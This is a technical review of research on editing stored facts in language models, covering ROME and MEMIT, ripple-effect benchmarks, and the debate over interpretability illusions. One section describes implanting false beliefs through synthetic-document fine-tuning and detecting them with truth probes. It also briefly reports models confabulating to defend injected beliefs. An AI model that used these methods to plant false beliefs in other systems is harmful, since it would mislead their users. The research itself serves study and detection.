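For short texts, an experimenter can change the entity, the attribute or the link between them largely independently. This result is stronger than entity–relation separability because the link itself can be edited. If the experimenter swaps Alice's and Bob's countries, France and Thailand remain the same countries, and the model's answers about where each person lives change accordingly.

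The result depends on having separate tokens for the entity and the attribute. The prompt "Paris is in the continent of" has no token for Europe, so there is no attribute tag to exchange. Feng and Steinhardt point out that the binding of a newly stated fact has to be in the hidden states, whereas recalling a trained fact draws on associations in the weights. Reading "Alice lives in France" doesn't change those weights.

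The tag swaps also move each country as a unit. If Alice's country becomes Thailand, her capital changes to match, and presumably her language and currency do too. So the swaps, like whole-state replacement, can't show whether the state for Thailand is a pointer or a bundle.

A state could keep its attributes separate by following the filler-role formula. A state for Paris might contain terms such as f_Europe ⊗ r_continent and f_French ⊗ r_language, and changing the continent would then mean exchanging one term. But the formula has worked well only for words in simple sentences, and the mixed results on RAVEL give little reason to expect such a sum for every trained attribute. REMEDI does not show whether states have this structure either. It can put a fact from the prompt into a person's state, but the model normally keeps the person and the fact at separate tokens and links them.

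## Writing the change into the weights: ROME and the tests of edited beliefs

Exchanging Alice's and Bob's countries affects a model's answers only while someone applies the edit. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome in every later conversation, researchers have to change its weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix in one layer. Other researchers then developed tests of how far such a change reaches, what it damages and whether the result counts as a belief.

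### Finding a place to edit

Meng and colleagues first looked for the hidden states that matter most for recall, using a noise-and-restore test they called causal tracing, which Wang and Xu later used too. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at the last token of the entity's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

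They then restored states while keeping the later MLP outputs at the same token fixed at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. The effect of the lowest-layer states therefore depends on the MLP layers in between. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers recall facts about an entity as the model processes the end of its name, and conjectured that any one of them could store any fact.

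### Adding an entry to a layer

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first helps turn the hidden state into a long list of activations, k. The second, W, turns k into the vector v that the layer adds to the hidden state, so v = W·k. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which k is a key that identifies the entity and v is a value that contains facts about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME adds one entry:

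1. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the activations at the last token. This gives the key k*.
2. Search for an MLP output at that token that makes "Rome" as likely as possible after "The Eiffel Tower is located in", while changing the predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible. This gives the value v*.
3. Change W so that it returns v* when it receives k*.

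The formula for the last step is

Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ  with  Λ = (v* − W·k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse helps to limit interference with them. The added matrix is one column vector multiplied by one row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Multiplying Ŵ by some other key k gives the effect of the edit elsewhere:

Ŵ·k = W·k + (v* − W·k*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

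The last fraction equals 1 when k is k*, so the layer returns exactly v*. For keys that have little in common with k*, the fraction is close to 0 and their values hardly change. Entities whose keys are similar to k* receive part of the edit, whether or not the new fact applies to them.

### An optimized value instead of a copied one

An experimenter could also copy the value from another entity, for example by storing the layer's output for "Colosseum" under the key for the Eiffel Tower. This would make a subject swap permanent, but the tower would probably also take on some features of an ancient amphitheatre. ROME avoids this by searching for a vector that produces the desired answer to one question and has little effect on how the model describes the tower.

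But a copied value is at least one the model computes for a real entity, while v* need not resemble the value the model would have learned if the tower had always stood in Rome. The safeguard in step 2 covers only continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a", which mostly concern what kind of thing the tower is, so it doesn't directly protect what the model believes about the tower's height or architect.

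A small forum experiment on GPT-J looked for a reusable pattern in these optimized values. Its author used ROME to reverse the gender that the model associated with 500 female and 500 male first names, and recorded the change in value, v* − v, for each. A linear classifier trained on 70% of these changes correctly labeled all the rest as female-to-male or male-to-female. The author then constructed the vector that the classifier rated most strongly as female-to-male and applied it to another name, which changed the model's answer to male. The vector left an already male name unchanged, and reversing its sign had the opposite effect, although it failed for the name Sabrina.

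So the optimized values share a direction that also works on names other than the one it came from, similar to the directions Chanin and colleagues averaged for "located in France". This is weak evidence about how GPT-J represents gender, because every female-to-male edit was optimized to promote the same word, which made the changes likely to have something in common. The test covered only a few names, and a reader of the post noted that the text after the gender also changed completely.

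### Scores on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Hernandez and colleagues later used for REMEDI. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer was more likely than the old one, and the last shows how often the right answer remained more likely for similar entities.

| Method | Original prompt | Rewordings | Similar entities |
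|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

MEND trains a second network to convert fine-tuning updates into more local changes. Each alternative to ROME either failed on many rewordings of the prompt or changed the model's answers about similar entities. ROME's edits were also weaker on rewordings, where the new answer led the old one by an average of 63 percentage points, compared with 98 on the original wording.

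The edit also led the model to invent supporting details, as REMEDI did for Euler. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

These scores depend on the next few words the model writes. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for longer passages and found that its results were barely related to the usual short-answer scores.

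### The tower that stayed in Paris

A 2022 forum post, *But is it really in Rome?*, describes informal tests of ROME, mostly on GPT-2. The edited model wrote as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt was about Rome and didn't name the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum. It still mentioned the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt about Paris.

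This follows from the formula, which stores the new value under the key for "Eiffel Tower", while a prompt about Paris produces a different key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction, so changing both "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" takes two edits. An edit can also fail when the prompt describes the subject instead of naming it. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

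The post also tested whether an edit to a word changes the concept behind it. Changing where cheese comes from had no effect on the French word "fromage", but it affected cheddar, feta and gouda to varying degrees. Editing "cheddar" reduced the probability of the true answer for "cheese" even more than for "cheddar" itself. Logically, a change to all cheese should apply to cheddar, but not necessarily the reverse. ROME can't represent this difference because an edit's effect on other words depends on how similar their keys are to the edited word's key. The author notes that the results varied considerably with the wording.

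### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to guide their choice of layer for ROME, and they took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this account on individual facts. If a fact is stored mainly in one layer, editing that layer should work best for that fact.

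The study used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but ROME still worked. At ROME's default layer, layer 6, the correlation between the strength of the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. Across the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

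ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to predict. But the researchers found the same mismatch with fine-tuning, whose success varied more, and with GPT-2 XL. They also changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer when noise was added to the name. This third task closely resembles causal tracing. Even then, tracing explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variation in editing success.

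Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what the others contribute. This fits the backup layers that Hochman and colleagues found. It also means that a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the original fact in the edited layer, since the edit may work through a normally inactive pathway.

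Runtime edits can also fail to change what is easy to read from a model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a model's decisiveness about an action was easy to read from its hidden states over the last tokens of its reasoning. Adding a vector associated with another action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector. Swapping a subspace never produced it, and replacing the entire state at up to 12 tokens produced it for 20.8% of pairs at the best layer.

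### Consequences that do not follow

CounterFact checks rewordings and similar entities, but changing one fact should also change related facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits benchmark to test this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 false facts about popular ones.

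One example gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should also list Prince as Nicholas's brother, give Nicholas as a brother of Prince Roger Nelson, and still give Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister. The table shows four more results for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts. It includes MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

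| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's brother is Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts that lead to the entity | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| The entity's other attributes | Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

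The last row is the most surprising. Cohen and colleagues included only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so an edit without side effects would score 100%. After ROME edits, the model still answered correctly only 37.6% of the time. ROME's good score for similar entities on CounterFact did not reveal this problem because that test has no questions about the edited entity's other attributes. By RAVEL's standard, ROME changed the target attribute but also disrupted most of the others.

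Transferring an edit to another name for the same entity was much easier, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. Popular entities were the hardest. On logical consequences, ROME scored 53.8% in GPT-J for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones, for which the model stores many more connected facts. In a sample of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, the model gave its original answer only 20.5% of the time. It gave an answer like "unknown" 45% of the time, and a wrong or unrelated answer in the remaining cases.

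Adding a sentence that begins "Imagine that" to the prompt worked better than ROME, by an average of 29 points in LLaMA. The model can evidently work out many of the consequences of a new fact when the fact is in the prompt. But its answers when told to imagine something are a poor test of what it believes.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on questions that require two to four facts in sequence. One question was which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. The true answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, is based there. The researchers edited two facts, making James Watt the creator and moving his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer Beijing. They kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and they counted a question as correct if the model answered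 any of three wordings correctly.

| Method, GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | With reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Models edited with MEMIT recalled nearly every new fact but gave the right final answer in only 7% of cases. Writing out the reasoning helped ROME-edited models most, probably because writing the intermediate name produces the key that retrieves the edited value. Without that step, the model may identify the intermediate entity only after the edited layer, a delay similar to the one Biran and colleagues found.

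These results are from 2023, but later work treats the problem as unsolved. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, calls logical generalization the most challenging kind of ripple effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) again uses GPT-J and MQuAKE, and scores questions separately by whether the edited fact comes first or second in the chain.

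### Damage beyond the edited entity

Some ROME edits made a model collapse immediately. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced these collapses to irregularities in the method's code. The corrected version no longer caused them, even after many edits in sequence. Other damage may result from how a model arranges related entities.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), using a two-layer transformer trained on an invented world. The world had 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders, and its relations linked each entity to its neighbours up to four steps away in either direction. After training, the model's hidden states formed rings that matched these orders, and the model could infer relations it had not seen directly.

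The researchers then used ROME to replace a correct neighbour with a false one. To measure the effect on the rings, they recorded the distances between all pairs of entity states in a matrix D and calculated

R = ‖D_edited − D_original‖ / ‖D_original‖

R is zero if every distance stays the same. The table shows the average effect on facts that the researchers set aside for the editor to preserve.

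| Distance between true and false answer | Change in accuracy, percentage points | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 steps | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 steps | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 steps | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Moving the answer to a neighbouring entity did little harm, but moving it two steps destroyed most of the model's knowledge. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, so contradicting other facts can't be the only cause of the damage. For these corrections, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. The link between distance and distortion also appeared with the other editors tested, including AlphaEdit, a newer method that tries to confine each weight change to directions that leave other stored facts alone.

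The invented world probably exaggerates the problem, since every entity's position there depends on all the others. Nishi and colleagues tested for the same effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose representations of the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements, such as that August comes eight months after January. As the false answers moved from one to three months off, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell. False facts can therefore damage unrelated abilities in a real model, but this experiment made 36 contradictory edits to twelve closely connected entities, so it doesn't show that a single edit about the Eiffel Tower would do the same.

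### Measuring the depth of a belief

Even a complete set of ripple-effect tests would leave open whether a model gives up an edited fact when someone challenges it. Slocum and colleagues included this in their three criteria: generality, robustness and internal representation. They compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with facts of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
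- false but conceivable events from before that date
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law

Slocum and colleagues described each fact in several paragraphs, including its background and consequences. This partly solves a problem with isolated edits, which often leave it unclear what else should change. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for instance, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same.

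For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the one that worked best. For mechanistic editing, they broke each description into single claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit. For the third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the false fact were true. The researchers then trained the model being edited on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. Each synthetic document began with a marker that the model received as input but wasn't trained to predict. This marker made the model less likely to mention the fact in unrelated conversations.

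**Generality.** Prompting and document training both led the model to use the facts in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them. For example, the model with the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the others.

**Robustness.** The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In other tests, they asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted and mechanistically edited models often gave up the fact. Document-trained models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference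 in Qwen3-32B. A model told to pretend that the fact was true did well on direct questions but poorly when it had to examine its own reasoning, so the document-trained models were probably not pretending.

A truth probe is a classifier trained to distinguish true from false statements using a model's hidden states. After either prompting or document training, a standard probe usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. Because this happened even with prompting, whose effects did not hold up when the model was challenged, the probe result alone is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

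Slocum and colleagues therefore made the probe more robust. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes on these and 20 untouched facts, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those implanted through synthetic documents about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a fact as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have used quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

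AlphaEdit's poor result also needs qualifying, because the method inserts short associations between a subject and an object, and this comparison used detailed stories. The researchers had to include enough context to make each claim clear, but the state at the end of the subject then also reflected that context, so the edit attached the new value to a key that mixed the subject with its context. Writing more versions of each claim didn't consistently help. The comparison is strong evidence that such edits can't yet implant a complex belief, but weaker evidence about a simple edit, such as changing where the model believes the Eiffel Tower is.

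Document training seems to generalize because it presents the fact in many settings. Making the documents more varied, while keeping their number fixed, barely changed direct answers but led the model to use the fact much more in indirect reasoning. ROME, by contrast, optimizes its value mainly on one question.

### Facts that stay brittle

None of the methods reliably implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge. Document-trained models could often spot such errors, including the inverse-cube law, when asked to criticise a text, and the probes could tell these facts apart from genuine knowledge. The model's initial estimate of the false answer's probability predicted much of the variation in success across the 24 facts, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. More documents strengthened belief in the egregious facts, but adding a persuasive prompt weakened it.

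An implausible fact conflicts with many others that the model's training still supports. Nishi and colleagues' edits did more damage the further they moved an entity, and Cohen and colleagues found that logical consequences were hardest to get right for popular entities. All three results suggest that how hard a belief is to change depends on how much else is connected to it, although the experiments measured this in different ways.

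Document training also has side effects. Without safeguards, models brought up the implanted fact in distantly related conversations. Even with safeguards, a model asked whether it had any surprising beliefs often named the implanted one. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that Qwen3-8B models trained on documents about one false fact also became worse at distinguishing real entities from invented ones.

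Their alternative is a single model that treats any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt as existing knowledge. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in the tag, then tested it on new facts. They counted a response as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

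This model did almost as well on indirect reasoning as models trained separately on each fact. But it was more likely to abandon the fact when a user pushed back, and it did worse on egregious facts and on events after its training data ended. Further training to stop it mentioning the tag improved several scores, but this rewarded the same behaviour that the tests measure. Its hidden states gave some independent support, since words such as "false" and "wrong" were much less prominent in them than in those of the original model given the same false facts.

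### Runtime edits and the same tests

No published study seems to have tested runtime swaps on RippleEdits, MQuAKE or the full set of belief-depth tests, but some have tested individual properties in other ways. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) tested robustness by editing, at runtime, what a model believed it had been asked. The edited belief usually survived even a warning that named the true request.

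| Property | Test of weight edits | Nearest test of runtime edits |
|---|---|---|
| The change carries over to new wordings | CounterFact rewordings | RAVEL's unseen contexts |
| The entity's other attributes stay the same | RippleEdits | RAVEL's Iso score |
| Later reasoning uses the change | MQuAKE | The Texas–California swap; tag swaps in the colour task |
| The change survives a challenge | Debate and self-criticism | Ou's warnings |
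| The new fact looks true internally | Truth probes | None found |

These are partial matches. The Texas–California swap does not change any stored fact about Dallas. Ou's edit was about the current request rather than a fact about the world, so the model had no trained knowledge that could contradict it.

Passing a behavioural test also doesn't show that a runtime edit has recreated the state behind a real belief. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined this in one Qwen and one Llama setting. Replacing the state in a single layer produced less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers. Added steering vectors reached 54% and 82% of the reference effect, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and vectors of natural size had almost no effect.

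A debate over several turns would be harder to run with a runtime edit than with a weight edit. The experimenter would have to repeat the runtime edit at every mention of the Eiffel Tower, including the model's own, and at descriptions that don't name it, such as "the famous tower in Paris".

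## When a swap works for the wrong reason

A swap can produce the intended answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This is a particular risk when researchers find the directions to swap by training on the intended answers, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can work by combining two directions that have no effect separately.

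### Two directions that do nothing alone

Suppose that part of a model represents each city with two numbers (the example is invented). The first is −1 for cities in Europe and 1 for cities in Asia, but no later part of the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. The second is 0 for every city, although later layers would respond to any other value, so this direction is dormant. For Paris, the model answers "Asia" if the following score is positive and "Europe" if it is negative:

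score = second number − 0.5

The −0.5 stands for what the rest of the model contributes. The state for Paris is (−1, 0) and the state for Tokyo is (1, 0). Along the diagonal between the two directions, Paris has the component (−0.5, −0.5) and Tokyo has (0.5, 0.5). A subspace swap removes the first and inserts the second:

h_new = (−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

| What the swap takes from Tokyo | New state for Paris | Score | Answer |
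|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | Europe |
| First number | (1, 0) | −0.5 | Europe |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | Europe |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 0.5 | Asia |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | −0.5 | Europe |

The cities differ only in the first number, but the diagonal swap turns part of that difference into a change in the second number. Replacing the whole state has no effect, so the model can't be using this part of its state to choose the continent. DAS could still select the diagonal, because its training rewards any direction whose swap produces "Asia".

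### The same effect in GPT-2

MLP layers have many disconnected directions, because their second matrix, W, maps the activations to a shorter vector. In GPT-2 Small, W turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues used sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, and the model has to supply the last word, "Mary". To do so, it relies partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, but the researchers used DAS to find a direction there that would transfer the order of the names from one sentence to another. They also found one in the hidden state after the same layer, and tested both on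 new names and sentence templates.

The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the preference has disappeared on average.

| What the swap exchanges | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's activations | −8% | 0% |
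| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction removes nearly half of the preference, although swapping all the MLP's activations slightly strengthens it. Most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, as in the invented example. The direction also worked on names and templates it wasn't trained on, so held-out tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

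The direction in the hidden state keeps most of its effect. The researchers found no direction there that leaves all later components unaffected, and they recommend searching in the hidden state rather than inside MLP layers. RAVEL already makes its swaps in the hidden state.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues used pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knew, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they learned one direction in an MLP layer that would change the model's answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". Swapping activations along this direction had a strong effect, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. Swapping all the layer's activations barely changed the model's preference between the two answers.

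Such a swap closely resembles a ROME edit. If x is the layer's list of activations for the Eiffel Tower, swapping a direction v changes the layer's output by

(vᵀx_donor − vᵀx) · Wv

ROME adds a rank-one matrix a·bᵀ to W, which changes the output by

(bᵀx) · a

Both expressions multiply a fixed vector by a number that depends on the activations. The vector pushes the model toward the new answer, and the number determines how strongly it does so for a given entity.

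The match isn't exact, because v must have length 1 while a and b can have any length. The researchers therefore removed the limit on v's length and replaced the donor with zeros. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the modified swap was close to ROME's edits on every measure they used. Without its disconnected part, the modified swap raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1% of the possible increase.

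This helps explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where causal tracing shows little sign of the fact. An edit needs activations that distinguish the Eiffel Tower from other entities, even if W normally discards them, and an output that can influence the answer. Many layers probably provide both. Conversely, for each one-direction swap, the researchers could construct a rank-one weight edit with the same effect at that token and nearly the same predictions overall.

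Makelov and colleagues don't consider a dormant pathway a flaw in ROME, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of DAS, rejects the word "illusion" and regards these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. It argues that there is no reason why a layer's activations should not vary naturally along the directions that the next matrix ignores.

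Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts can reject a correct direction. They use a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input into the first and third of three hidden units and leaves the second at 0. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. Patching that unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the third unit's direction has a disconnected part, because changes in the second and third units can cancel. When they remove that part, patching raises the output only to 1.8.

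That figure comes from leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1 to make the failure worse, but at that length the swap formula gives an output of 5, and the correct direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the network's output depends on only one direction of its hidden units, and removing the disconnected part from either candidate leaves that same direction. Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds, since the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

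They also object to the experiments, interpreting a swap that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component matters if swapping it removes half of the preference, even if that swap alone rarely changes the answer.

The factual-recall experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may represent only "answer Rome", and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could do that. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. This objection is much weaker against the experiment on names, which used new examples.

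The two sides still disagree about whether the MLP direction is part of the model's own mechanism. A layer could contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel. In the invented example, swapping the other diagonal would lower the score by 1, exactly offsetting the first swap. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that the two sides differ more over interpretation than over the results.

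### When a part does more than the whole

A learned swap sometimes has a larger effect than replacing the entire state, but this doesn't show that the swap has isolated the attribute especially well. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why. If we divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of replacing the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the combined effect of the others must move the answer in the opposite direction.

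In one example, the donor's state differs from the receiver's by (1, 0), and the score is the sum of a state's two numbers. Replacing the whole state raises the score by 1. Swapping only the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, and swapping the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. Swapping the halfway direction raises the score more than replacing the whole state because it also changes the second number, which is the same in both states.

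In a typical case from RAVEL, Llama-3.2-3B has to name a city's language. Replacing the last layer's whole state at the final token has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. Swapping just one learned direction in that state had a larger effect on all 100 test pairs. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of changing the prompt, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, brought the results close to that effect.

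A benchmark that counts changed answers can hide this excess, because once the answer has changed, a stronger effect doesn't change the score. But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is useless. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the hidden-state direction that Makelov and colleagues defend also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%).

### States the model never produces

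A patch can also create a state outside the range the model produces on its own. Suppose the model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates can do this for almost any shape. They also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods: edits based on average differences (like Feng and Steinhardt's), sparse autoencoders, and a version of DAS.

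An edited state that differs from natural ones is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. Otherwise, it may activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that chooses class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A states activate the first or second unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states changes the decision to A, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural state activates. The edit appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises A, although it works through a different mechanism. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so a test in one context could miss the failure.

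Grant and colleagues' partial remedy is to train the swap to produce states close to an average of natural states with the intended combination of values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making DAS less accurate. In a synthetic task, swaps that produced states further from natural ones also transferred less well to new classes. They caution that smaller departures from natural states reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't rule them out.

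The remedy is hard to apply to false beliefs. No real city is in both France and Asia, so there are no natural states to average. A swap that changes only Paris's continent creates an unfamiliar combination, which the model may not process through its usual pathways.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS looks for linear directions. If a model stored an attribute in a more complicated way, a non-linear method could convert the hidden state into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the conversion, this method can match any algorithm to any network under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it. A flexible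 enough conversion can then compute the desired answer itself and select a state that produces it.

The tests used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task with Mary and John. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed how well the model itself could do the task.

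The non-linear maps worked on new sentences but failed on names absent from training. Testing on new entities is therefore an important safeguard, though Sutter and colleagues offer no principled rule for how flexible a map should be. Restricting a search to linear directions may miss little. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had not yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though a linear search would be poorly suited to finding one.

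### Routes that a patch overwrites

Replacing a state also erases what earlier layers computed at that token. If a model has several ways to recall a fact, a successful patch may reveal only one of them.

Dynamic weight grafting, a method from 2025, avoids this problem by moving weights instead of states. It replaces the original model's weights with those of a version fine-tuned on new facts, but only at selected tokens. In the experiments, the model retrieved these facts by two routes. One adds information about the relation to the entity's tokens while the model processes the name, and the other recalls the relation at the final token. An edit at the entity's tokens could therefore leave the second route intact, which is another reason a failed swap doesn't show that attributes are entangled.

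### Noise, metrics and groups of layers

Where a fact appears to be located depends on how researchers measure it, even when the model and the facts are the same. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the search for important MLP layers in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They disrupted each prompt either by adding random noise to the entity's name, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by replacing the name with another, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

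With noise, the influence of the restored layers peaked clearly around layer 16, but with replaced names the peak nearly vanished. Across groups of restored layers of different sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the model's knowledge of the entity. In GPT-2 Small, heads that normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name in the Mary and John task gave the two names almost equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21, after the researchers added noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing names where possible, though they don't conclude that results obtained with noise are wrong.

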